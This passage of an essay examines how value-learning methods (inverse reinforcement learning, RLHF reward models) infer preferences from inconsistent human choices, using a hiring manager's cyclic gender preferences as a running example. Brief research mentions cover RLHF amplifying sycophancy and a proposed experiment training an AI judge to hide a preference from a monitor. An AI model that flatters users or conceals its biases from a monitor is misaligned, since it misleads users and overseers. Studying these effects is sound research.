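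But answering a question is also behaviour. If we include answers in the policy, the theorem applies to them too, and a planner could make people misreport what they want. Answers also vary with circumstances. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational response to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. We would have to decide whether the argument corrected them or merely wore them down. We would have to make the same decision about Lichtenstein and Slovic's roulette players, most of whom gave up their reversals when questioned.

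### Normative assumptions

Most people would immediately reject the degenerate pairs. They would judge that someone who jumps out of the way of a bus does not want it to hit them. This judgement rules out a huge number of reward functions, including the reversal of any sensible one, but it relies on an assumption about the planner, that people usually avoid what they hate when they easily can.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the reward function, the planner or both that observation can't supply but that lets a learner focus on good explanations. They compare the need for it to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be.

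Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to human observers too, yet people constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and often agree. The researchers conclude that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. The researchers find this hopeful, because a machine might need only a few such assumptions before it could learn the rest from data.

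Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, uses axioms about how an error-prone person chooses to infer their true preference from their choices. If the axioms hold, the choices identify a single utility function for that preference (up to the usual rescaling) and how prone the person is to choose each option. We can check whether the choice frequencies fit the axioms, but we can't check in the same way whether the utility function matches what the person truly prefers, because a different account of the errors could produce the same frequencies.

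### The economists' version

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin had already argued that choices don't determine well-being even if people never make mistakes. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they point out that a person's well-being may depend on the options she turned down as well as the one she took. Their deliberately extreme example is someone whose utilities are

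u(death, when only death is available) > u(cake, when both are available) > u(death, when both are available)

Suppose a person rationally takes cake whenever she can, but is best off when a painful death is her only option. Asking her to choose between having both options and having only death would not reveal this, because being offered that choice makes cake available to her, and she will take it.

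Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) prove in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that, for any pattern of choices and any situation a person could face, some assignment of well-being makes all the choices rational and that situation the best one for the person. The proof is trivial, as they say. People choose among the options within a menu, so their choices never show whether they would have been better off with a different menu.

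Some preferences are obvious, but others are hard to infer from choices. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. This doesn't mean they are happier with the unequal split. They may dislike getting less than the stranger but dislike hurting the stranger even more, in which case they would be happiest if somebody else imposed the equal split. This could also explain the dispute between neighbours, where people preferred the unequal settlement in direct comparison but rated the equal one higher when it was presented alone.

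Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem, the planner is perfectly rational, but the reward can depend on the menu. Assuming that people are rational therefore isn't enough to identify their values. We also have to assume something about what they can care about.

Kőszegi and Rabin are nevertheless optimistic about learning from choices, including mistaken ones. Suppose a woman sees a fair coin land heads three times. She then chooses a bet that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails over one that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. After three tails, she favours heads in the same way, and before any flips she takes whichever bet pays more overall. If we assume that money is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must believe that a run of one side makes the other more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

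Once we know that she mistakenly thinks tails is due after a run of heads, we can learn from otherwise baffling choices. After three heads, she prefers 4 apples for heads and 4 oranges for tails to 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails. She is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side she thinks is due, so she likes oranges more than apples. But her choices would also fit the explanation that she makes no mistake and simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin reject that explanation because it is contrived and explains little else.

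Choosing between two explanations of someone's behaviour is harder when both are plausible. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) describes a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetics and predicts that she will, but asks for them during labour. She may have failed to imagine how bad the pain would be, in which case her later choice is better for her. Or she may have wanted a natural birth all along but lacked the self-control to go through with it, in which case it would be better to hold her to the plan. Both theories explain what she did, but they imply opposite conclusions about what is best for her. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other situations in which the theories make different predictions, as economists do with any rival theories.

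### The hiring cycle without Dilution

The hiring manager's figure 8 is just as ambiguous. At least four compatible pairs explain it.

| What he values | How his values become choices | Is there a second preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Men | He hides this when only gender differs | Yes, a concealed one for men |
| Women | An association he rejects sways him when the degrees differ | Yes, an unconscious one for men |
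| A woman when the degrees match, a man when they differ | He always picks what he values most | No |
| A man when the degrees match, a woman when they differ | He always picks what he values least | No |

We can dismiss the last row by assuming that people don't systematically defeat their own aims. The third row is harder to dismiss. In it, the manager has no conflict, just one reward function that depends on the menu. The polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple has the same kind of reward function, and we wouldn't say she has a secret preference about apples.

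Cunningham and de Quidt's utility formula depends on the comparator. We could call the whole of u(x, z) the manager's reward function and describe him as perfectly rational. His behaviour doesn't require us to divide it into an explicit part and an implicit part. But the formula does restrict how the reward can depend on the comparator. Without restrictions, a menu-dependent reward could explain any set of choices, including the square cycle, so it couldn't predict his choice between the next pair of candidates.

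Suppose we accept the formula, with Equivalence and separability, but not Dilution. We can then reverse every implicit preference without changing any behaviour. Choose a number C at least as large as the largest influence, and make three substitutions:

- κ′_i = −κ_i, so each implicit preference changes direction;
- θ′_i = C − θ_i, so influence now falls wherever it used to rise;
- v′(x) = v(x) + C Σ x_i κ_i, so the explicit values make up the difference.

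The new utility of a target is

v(x) + C Σ x_i κ_i − Σ x_i κ_i (C − θ_i) = v(x) + Σ x_i κ_i θ_i

which is exactly the old one. With C = 1, this gives the earlier example in which the manager implicitly prefers women instead of men but makes the same choices by the same margins.

The reversal works for any number of attributes, and for ratings as well as choices, because it leaves every utility unchanged. It is closely related to Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. We therefore can't determine from more data of the same kind whether mixing strengthens or weakens implicit preferences. Some data would refute both views, such as one figure 8 that reveals an implicit preference for men and another that reveals one for women. But no set of choices and ratings can refute Dilution without also refuting its opposite.

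We can use the manager's own account to choose between these interpretations only if we make another assumption. Cunningham and de Quidt define an explicit preference as the part of his valuation that stays the same whoever the comparator is. If he says that he prefers women, we have to assume that he is reporting this part before we can conclude that his explicit preference favours women and his implicit one favours men.

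Dilution resolves this ambiguity by allowing only planners in which mixing never weakens an implicit preference's effect on comparisons. Combined with Equivalence and separability, it makes the figure 8 consistent with only one direction of the manager's implicit gender preference. But his choices do not establish that Dilution is true.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this makes Dilution a modest normative assumption. It doesn't imply that either attitude is a mistake. The manager's implicit preference for men could be what he really wants but hides, or it could come from an unconscious association and be something he would disown. To infer his values from the direction of this preference, we need another assumption about which of these is happening.

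Support for Dilution has to come from other evidence about how people decide. Suppose the manager picked the man every time once nobody could see his choices. Concluding that he had been hiding a preference for men would assume that people act more on their own values in private. He might instead value fairness to women and live up to it only when someone is watching.

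## How value-learning methods handle inconsistent people

Programmers who build value-learning systems get around the impossibility theorem by choosing a planner in advance. The most common planner treats every inconsistency as noise.

### The standard model of noisy choice

Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often. A person picks option a from a set with probability

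P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b))

where r is the reward, the sum runs over every option b in the set, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. With two options, only the difference in reward matters. If β is 1, an option with an advantage of 1 unit wins 73% of the time, and one with an advantage of 2 units wins 88% of the time.

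Suppose the hiring manager's choices are noisy in this way, but follow the comparator-dependent utilities from the figure 8 example. When the degrees match, the woman's utility is 0.8 higher than the man's, and he picks her 69% of the time. When the degrees differ, the man's utility is 1 higher, and he picks the woman 27% of the time.

Suppose a learner fits one fixed reward per candidate to equal numbers of the four choices. The best fit puts the men's rewards 0.08 above the women's and predicts that the manager will pick the woman 48% of the time in every pair. The manager appears to barely care about gender, because his explicit preference for women and his implicit preference for men nearly cancel. More data would only make the 0.08 estimate more precise.

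Even the direction depends on which pairs somebody happened to collect:

| Share of pairs with matching degrees | Inferred gender preference |
|---|---|
| 75% | Women, by 0.34 |
| 50% | Men, by 0.08 |
| 25% | Men, by 0.51 |

The manager is the same in every row. The overall average would look fine, but a researcher could notice the problem by checking the predictions separately for cases where the degrees match and cases where they differ.

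### Building in a known bias

If we suspect a particular bias, we can write it into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) keeps the Boltzmann noise but also allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting.

Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person who discounts this way would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so they plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind when day 30 arrives.

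The algorithm calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, given what the person did. In one example, a person eats out three times, twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian cafe, which she reaches by a long detour that avoids the donut shop. The algorithm gives a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, since the detour suggests that she was avoiding temptation. Without hyperbolic discounting in its model, the algorithm infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise.

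Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's inference with the judgments of 50 people, 54% of whom also thought she preferred the cafe. With so few people, 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split. Even if the observers and the algorithm agreed, both could be wrong about what she preferred.

A programmer could handle the hiring manager the same way by replacing his fixed rewards with Cunningham and de Quidt's utility formula. The learner could then predict both the 69% and the 27%. It could also measure how far his attitude shifts (from 0.8 in favour of women to 1 in favour of men), whereas a single figure 8 shows only the direction. But it would still need Dilution to identify the preference for men as the implicit one, and somebody would have to specify whether that preference is a bias or a value.

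Researchers are still adding to these models of people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets a person's foresight vary from one situation to another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption, shared by earlier work on human error, that a person's way of behaving stays fixed while the machine observes them.

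A known bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person steers away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her route doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better, which does reveal it.

### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself with a neural network, because nobody can list every bias in advance. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. One kind planned perfectly, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of the first six.

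The method assumes that a person plans in the same way on every grid. That assumption alone doesn't stop the network from inferring that people are trying to get as little reward as possible. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two further assumptions. The first was that some rewards are known, so they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. The second was that people are nearly optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust to the person.

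They scored each method by how much reward a machine would earn for the person by acting on what it had inferred:

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86% |
| Learn the planner, with neither aid | 3% |

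Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with additional aids. Without either aid, the method learned almost nothing useful, much as we would expect from the impossibility theorem.

The network was also an imperfect planner. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the reward and the network about 87%. The exact algorithm also recovered at least 96% for four of the five noiseless biased people, although it did not account for their biases. But it did badly with most of the noisy ones, and its average was only 72%.

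These figures are outdated and come from toy problems with no real people, but the need for known rewards is likely to persist. Barron and colleagues' hiring experiment shows how researchers might meet that need. Employers were paid for picking the candidate who was better at logic, so the researchers knew what the employers were supposed to want. A learner could study the employers' mistakes and correct for the same mistakes elsewhere. It would have to assume that people err in the same way when they choose for their own reasons, which is doubtful for somebody who is hiding a preference.

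### Combining feedback, and looking for close decisions

People also reveal what they want through corrections, comparisons and instructions. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a framework by Jeon and colleagues that treats all of these as Boltzmann choices. For example, a demonstration is a choice among all the things the person could have demonstrated. Every kind of feedback is then evidence about the same reward function, so a learner can combine it.

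Combining different kinds of feedback helps if their errors are unrelated, but it doesn't explain why they conflict. If the manager picks the woman but rates the man higher, a learner that converts the ratings into a choice and gives both equal weight will infer no preference, whereas Cunningham and de Quidt would infer an implicit preference for men.

Another approach is to look for more informative decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests are ambiguous, the decision depends on how the doctor weighs unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack. Every doctor makes the same decision when the tests leave no doubt, so that decision reveals nothing about those weights.

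Let c be the harm of treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the harm of failing to treat a sick one. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at 10% therefore considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The number of observations a learner needs to estimate c to within ε is proportional to 1/(p × ε), where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. The learner needs twice as many observations to halve the error, or to keep the same error when borderline cases are half as common.

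Laidlaw and Russell prove that the method can also work for some doctors who decide badly, such as those who ignore part of the medical record. The method then requires the set of rules the doctor considers, or at least a family of possible sets that meets a further technical condition, as well as the true probability of a heart attack in each case.

Cunningham and de Quidt similarly recommend using choices where people are nearly indifferent. But Laidlaw and Russell's basic model assumes one stable trade-off, and the hiring manager's weight on gender changes with the comparator. Close decisions alone therefore wouldn't reveal a single weight for him. The decisions would also have to vary in how many attributes differ between the candidates.

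### When the model of the person is wrong

All of these methods will misdescribe real people to some extent, so it matters how much damage a small error does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the standard models are robust to, and found that a learner that assumes perfect optimality is robust to none.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality leaves more room for error. If the person takes every available action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, the learner will still identify the best behaviour, even if the frequencies don't follow the exponential formula. It will also rank the worse behaviours correctly, but only if its sole mistake is about β. The hiring manager doesn't meet even the weaker condition, at least if his values attach to candidates and not to pairs. His choices form a cycle, so however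 he ranks the four candidates, he usually picks the worse one in at least one of the pairs.

In these results, a reward function is either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all behaviour identically, to 1, where they rank it in the opposite order. They proved that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce an error of almost any size on this scale. The proof covers Boltzmann rationality and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward.

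For example, two people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. Somebody who slightly prefers A might choose it 50.1% of the time, and somebody who slightly prefers B might choose A 49.9% of the time.

A machine that makes the wrong choice for somebody who is nearly indifferent does them little harm. The hiring manager's case is more worrying, because the learner's estimate for him is also close to zero and could easily change sign, even though he isn't nearly indifferent in any of the four choices.

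The same paper proves that a slightly wrong discount rate can cause large errors. Suppose a reward function includes a bonus of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If each step multiplies future rewards by 0.9, the penalty counts as 900 and the two cancel, so a learner that assumes 0.9 can't detect the bonus or the penalty. If the true rate is 0.91, the penalty counts as 910 and every visit to the room has a net value of −10, which could easily outweigh the things the person really cares about.

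These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out strange reward functions in advance might avoid some of them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they also cite experiments in which wrong models of people led to large errors that shrank as the models improved.

But even a correct model of a person's bias may not be enough to infer their preferences. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify what would be best for them. Evans and colleagues built this bias into their algorithm, which gave a probability instead of a definite answer in their donut example. The theorem suggests that more observations wouldn't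 always settle such cases.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. If a reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour would, apart from ordinary estimation error. A wrong β only rescales the reward. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because it limits the error in the reward and not just in the behaviour. But the result doesn't help with the hiring manager, because no fixed rewards for the four candidates would produce his cycle.

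A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They simulated many such mistakes in small grids, and the typical mistake made no difference to how well the robot performed. They also proved that these mistakes cancel out on average if the person would have made the same choice from either set of options and the robot is as likely to imagine too many options as too few. In the worst cases, though, the robot believes the person picked the worst option available and infers the opposite of what she wants.

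Cunningham and de Quidt's method has the same weakness, because a researcher who is wrong about the comparator could infer an implicit preference that doesn't exist.

Finally, a learning method can rest on a wrong assumption about what people are judging. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People compared short clips of play, and the method treated their choices as judgments of only what happened within each clip. But people also prefer clips that end in a promising position, so the trained player climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy and a colleague proposed adding the value of the final position to each clip's score, so that the method can separate what people want from what they see as a step towards it.

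### Scores and comparisons of language model answers

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that earn a high reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most reward models still use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to the other depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. The Bradley–Terry model is Boltzmann rationality with two options, so it would average out a figure 8 in people's feedback, as Boltzmann rationality did for the hiring manager.

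Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), recommends the model for its simplicity but doesn't claim it captures every reason people's preferences vary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives some of those reasons, such as annotators favouring longer answers or rewarding confident wrong answers.

Developers can also ask for a score for each answer. Bansal and colleagues found in 2024 that scores and rankings imply inconsistent preferences, whether the feedback comes from people or AI systems. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied this in four open language models acting as judges. The researchers wrote pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well but differed in style, such as how assertive they were, and told the judges to consider only the instructions.

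Between 85% and 93% of the pairs tied when the judges scored the answers separately from 1 to 7, but only 2% to 7% tied when the same judges compared the answers directly. So in at least 80% of the pairs, a judge gave both answers the same score but still picked a winner when comparing them.

In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the direct comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by scores. A reward model trained on the comparisons would therefore learn more about style than one trained on the scores. The judges were small and medium-sized models from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models. The experiments also didn't test human annotators.

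Suppose one of these judges prefers an assertive answer in a direct comparison but gives both answers the same score when rating each alone. It is much more likely that the seven-point scale is too coarse to register a slight preference than that the judge implicitly dislikes assertiveness. But Cunningham and de Quidt's method, applied mechanically, would lead us to infer the dislike, because in all three of their psychological models an implicit preference has the most influence in separate evaluation. As with the students who priced CD players, a disagreement between two formats isn't enough to reveal a second preference.

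### Models that allow cycles

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists preference cycles among the ways people violate the Bradley–Terry model, and traces them to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

Fitting a single reward to cyclic feedback can reverse the average preference between two groups of answers, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows with an artificial example. Among four answers, a, b, c and d, b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. When a or b is compared with c or d, the average log-odds favour a and b. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives c and d a higher average reward, so training could push a language model towards the wrong kind of answer. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

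One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (developed by Munos and colleagues), accepts the cycle without explaining it. The method treats training as a game between two players. In the hiring example, each player would name a candidate and win as often as the manager prefers that candidate to the other player's. The best strategy is to name one of the two men at random. Against either woman, one man wins 31% of the time and the other 73%, which averages 52%. Being two percentage points above 50% is enough that a system trained this way would never recommend a woman.

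Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, try to describe the cycle itself. They split the average margins in a set of comparisons into a ranking part, which gives every option a score, and a cyclic part, which no scores can reproduce.

If the hiring manager is indifferent between candidates who differ only in their degrees, the ranking part of his margins puts men 0.1 ahead of women. The cyclic part is a loop through the four candidates with a strength of 0.9. Together, they give the margins in the original example, where the woman with the MBA beats the man with the MBA by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and he beats the woman with the PhD by 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

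The 0.9 equals θ_mixed − θ_direct, the change in gender's influence that makes the figure 8 possible. It would stay the same whatever the manager explicitly thought of each candidate. The 0.1 is less useful because it mixes his explicit preference for women with the average effect of his implicit preference for men.

However, a cyclic part will appear in almost any real data, even when people answer at random. Ten options make 45 pairs, and the ranking part has 9 free numbers while the cyclic part has 36. Together they can fit any set of margins perfectly, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that the cycles are real.

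To find structure, Singh and Davidov look for the smallest collection of three-way cycles that reproduces the cyclic part. They acknowledge that the data generally can't show directly whether the smallest collection is the right one. They also expect ties for the smallest collection to be rare, but the manager's loop produces one. The loop can be built from two three-way cycles that share the pair of women or from two that share the pair of men. With the four candidates, an implicit preference for a single attribute always creates this tie.

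Pooling feedback from different people adds another difficulty, since the majority's choices can form a cycle even when no one person's do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't identify the different types of annotator who made them. Identifying those types requires people to rank at least three answers.

A better test of a cyclic model is whether it predicts comparisons it wasn't fitted to. Cunningham and de Quidt's formula at least makes such predictions, because it ties the cycle to attributes that new options can share. It also rules out square cycles. A model that assigns a separate number to every loop neither predicts new comparisons nor rules out square cycles.

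### What a test of Dilution would need

None of these studies tests Dilution. Tripathi and colleagues came closest, in an experiment that mixed assertiveness with a difference in quality by having the assertive answer break one or more of the formatting instructions. But they never paired an assertive answer that followed the instructions with a plain one that broke them, so they had only half of the mixed comparisons a figure 8 requires. The answers also weren't nearly balanced, because the judges were supposed to reward following the instructions.

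A better experiment would combine tone with something that annotators hardly care about, such as whether an answer uses bullet points or paragraphs. An annotator with an implicit preference for assertive answers might then choose

- the plain bullet points over the assertive ones,
- the assertive bullet points over the plain paragraphs,
- the plain paragraphs over the assertive ones,
- the assertive paragraphs over the plain bullet points.

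The same annotator would have to make all four choices more than once, with other tasks in between. The researchers would also have to tell annotators that every answer is equally accurate, because annotators might otherwise reasonably take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Rewriting an answer to sound assertive can also change its length, so the researchers would have to check each version for other differences.

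This would look for an implicit preference by assuming Dilution. Researchers could test part of that assumption by adding a third and fourth difference and checking whether tone's influence keeps moving in the same direction. But choices and ratings alone can't show whether that direction is up or down.

To settle the direction, researchers would need people whose hidden preference they already knew. They could create such a preference by paying annotators a small bonus for each assertive answer they pick and fining them if an observer guesses what the bonus is for. If these annotators picked assertive answers mainly when the answers also differed in layout, mixing would have strengthened a preference the researchers knew was hidden. Researchers could do the same with an AI judge by training it to favour assertive answers and penalising it when a monitor detects this. They could also run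 every comparison in a fresh session, so the judge's earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

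## Which of two conflicting preferences should a system serve?

Suppose the hiring manager's company gives him an assistant that draws up shortlists, and the assistant has correctly learned that he explicitly prefers women and implicitly prefers men. Someone still has to decide which preference, if either, the shortlists should follow.

### Three people with two preferences

Much depends on what the preferences are about and who has to live with the result. Imagine three people whose implicit preferences we know for certain:

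- A caseworker divides money between welfare applicants. She treats Black and white applicants equally when race is the only difference, but favours the white applicant when their work histories differ too.
- A man picks the thriller over the romance when both films are new or both are old. When one is new and the other old, he picks the romance. He loves romances, but his friends would tease him about it.
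- A woman gives money to charity when both payments are certain or both are risky. When only one payment is risky, she keeps the money, like the participants with selfish cycles in Exley's data.

The argument for serving the explicit preference is that people act on it when they can see exactly what they are deciding. When the applicants differ only in race, the caseworker can't mistake the choice for one about work histories. She would probably also defend equal treatment to the applicants themselves. If her implicit preference comes from an unconscious association, she would disown it, and an assistant that copied it would automate something she is trying to get rid of.

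The most direct choice is often also the one where social pressure is strongest. A man may pick a thriller over a romance because he doesn't want his friends to see him pick the romance, though he would pick it every time if he were alone. An assistant that took his direct choices at face value would keep recommending thrillers, and his friends' opinion would determine what he watched even when they weren't there. His taste harms nobody, so the case for serving the implicit preference is strong. The assistant would have to be tactful, since a screen full of romances on a shared television would expose him. It could mix romances with films that differ in other ways, since he already feels free to choose them in that setting.

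The caseworker might also be hiding a true preference, but that wouldn't be a good reason to act on it, because the applicants would suffer the consequences. The same objection applies to both of the hiring manager's preferences. Candidates can reasonably expect an employer to judge them on how well they would do the job, so his explicit preference for women doesn't settle whom to shortlist either.

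The woman with the charity is the hardest of these cases. She is entitled to keep her money, and her choices fit two explanations. She may give only because refusing looks bad, in which case a system that served her explicit preference would take her money because of social pressure. Or she may sincerely want to be generous and use risk as an excuse not to give, in which case a system that served her implicit preference would help her fall short of her own standard.

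So it makes sense to ask who bears the consequences before asking which preference is more authentic. If other people do, neither preference should decide the matter alone. If the chooser does, the source of the conflict matters more. A preference that prevails in private has a better claim than one the person gives up on learning they have it. A system often won't know the source. A sensible default is then to offer both options, in private if possible, and let the person choose. This is only a partial solution, because one option has to be listed first, and the order can influence the choice.

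### Counting only the choices that agree

Economists often judge how well off people are by whether they get what they would choose. Thoma (2020) notes that this approach reflects some humility about what is good for others. The approach is hard to apply when a person's choices conflict, and *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to keep it without deciding what anybody truly wants.

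They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. This has to hold whatever the other options are, and under all conditions, such as the time of day or the order of a list, that might affect the choice without affecting what the options are worth. An option is a welfare optimum within a set if the person doesn't unambiguously choose any other option in the set over it.

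In one of their examples, someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. The choices of a over b and b over c are unambiguous, but the comparison between a and c is ambiguous because the person picks c when only those two are available and a when b is available too. When all three are available, a is the only optimum. When only a and c are available, both count as optima, even though the person always picks c.

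Bernheim and Rangel prove that unambiguous choices never form a cycle, provided we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. If they did form a cycle, every option in it would lose unambiguously to another, so the person could not choose anything from the set of those options, even though they have to choose something.

To apply this to the hiring manager, we need to know how he chooses among more than two candidates. Suppose he truly prefers men and doesn't care about degrees, but follows a rule never to pick a man if an otherwise identical woman is available.

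| Candidates available | His pick |
|---|---|
| A man and a woman with the same degree | The woman |
| A man and a woman with different degrees | The man |
| Both women and one man | Either woman |
| Both men and one woman | The man whose degree differs from hers |
| All four | Either woman |

The four candidates make six pairs, and only two give unambiguous choices: the woman with the MBA over the man with the MBA, and the woman with the PhD over the man with the PhD. The pairs that differ in both gender and degree are ambiguous. For instance, he picks the man with the PhD over the woman with the MBA when they are the only candidates, but he might pick her when all four are available. The two same-gender pairs are excluded because he is indifferent between the candidates in each.

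This is little to go on, and it favors one of his two preferences. When all four candidates are available, only the women count as optima, although he truly prefers men. He never breaks his rule, so the surviving comparisons all reflect it, while the choices that reveal his preference for men cancel out. If the shortlist contains only the man with the PhD and the woman with the MBA, both are optima and the criterion gives no guidance. If he follows the rule only when someone might notice, even the two surviving comparisons disappear, because in private he picks the man.

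We can recover some guidance by excluding choices that were mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person misunderstood the options, for example because they weren't paying attention, forgot something relevant or wrongly predicted the consequences. They mention American visitors to Britain who step in front of cars because they looked only to the left, not because they wanted to be run over.

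The manager who follows a rule understands his options, so we have no choices to exclude. The case for exclusion is stronger for a manager with an unconscious association. If the association makes him overestimate how well men will do the job, his mixed choices rest on bad forecasts, and excluding them leaves only choices that favour women. But we would need evidence about how the people he hires perform to show that his forecasts are wrong.

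Bernheim and Rangel object to asking people which of their choices to follow, because the answer would be one more choice, made under its own conditions, and we would need a reason to rank it above the others. Their example is someone who prefers x at the moment of consumption and y the day before. Asking her in advance can't settle whether advance choices are better, because her answer is itself an advance choice. The manager's case is similar. Asking whether he would rather we followed his direct choices or his mixed ones makes gender the obvious subject, so he will presumably answer as he does when only gender differs.

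The objection is right that no way of asking is neutral, but a system can still learn by asking in several ways. If the woman with the charity names the same yearly donation in private as in front of her colleagues, concern for her reputation probably isn't what makes her generous.

### Whether a consistent chooser exists underneath

Other economists try to work out what people truly want by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe such a chooser exists.

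Some choices are clearly mistakes, such as picking the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity. Other cases are harder to judge. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. These prices could be called inconsistent, but it is unclear which one is the mistake.

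Infante and colleagues use an imagined example to show that better reasoning might not resolve a conflict between preferences. Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations, so he knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and what the fruit would do for his health. He may still find that these facts don't determine which is better overall. If so, he makes no error by following the same inclination as Joe and taking whichever is more prominent. We could insist that he form a consistent preference, but he might have to pick one arbitrarily, and it would be odd to say that Joe had that preference all along.

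In the hiring manager's case, the strength of this objection depends on why he chooses as he does. A manager who follows a rule or protects his reputation isn't reasoning badly. Even with SuperReasoner's powers, he could go on choosing in a figure 8, so removing his reasoning errors wouldn't tell us which preference to serve. But a manager with an unconscious association has already consciously concluded that gender shouldn't matter. We can therefore call the association a mistake by his own standards without assuming that he has a complete set of rational preferences about everything else.

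*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies along similar lines, defending corrected preferences by appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and not how she arrived at them. On this view, a corrected preference is one she would have if her attitudes were consistent, so there is no need to find a rational chooser inside her. For example, the caseworker may believe that race has nothing to do with need and intend to divide the money by need, yet favour white applicants. Her attitudes conflict, and they would fit together if she lost the bias.

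This answers the complaint about psychology but leaves other questions open. The caseworker's attitudes would also be consistent if she kept the bias and gave up her belief in equal treatment. To choose between these changes, we need to know which attitude matters more to her, or to decide that one of them is wrong. Joe, moreover, may have no conflicting attitudes to reconcile.

Infante and colleagues don't object to a more modest exercise that they call regularisation. A doctor who has to decide for a patient may adjust the patient's inconsistent answers to fit a usable model, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. Many recommendation systems also need a single ranking, and their designers could likewise say that they imposed one for that reason.

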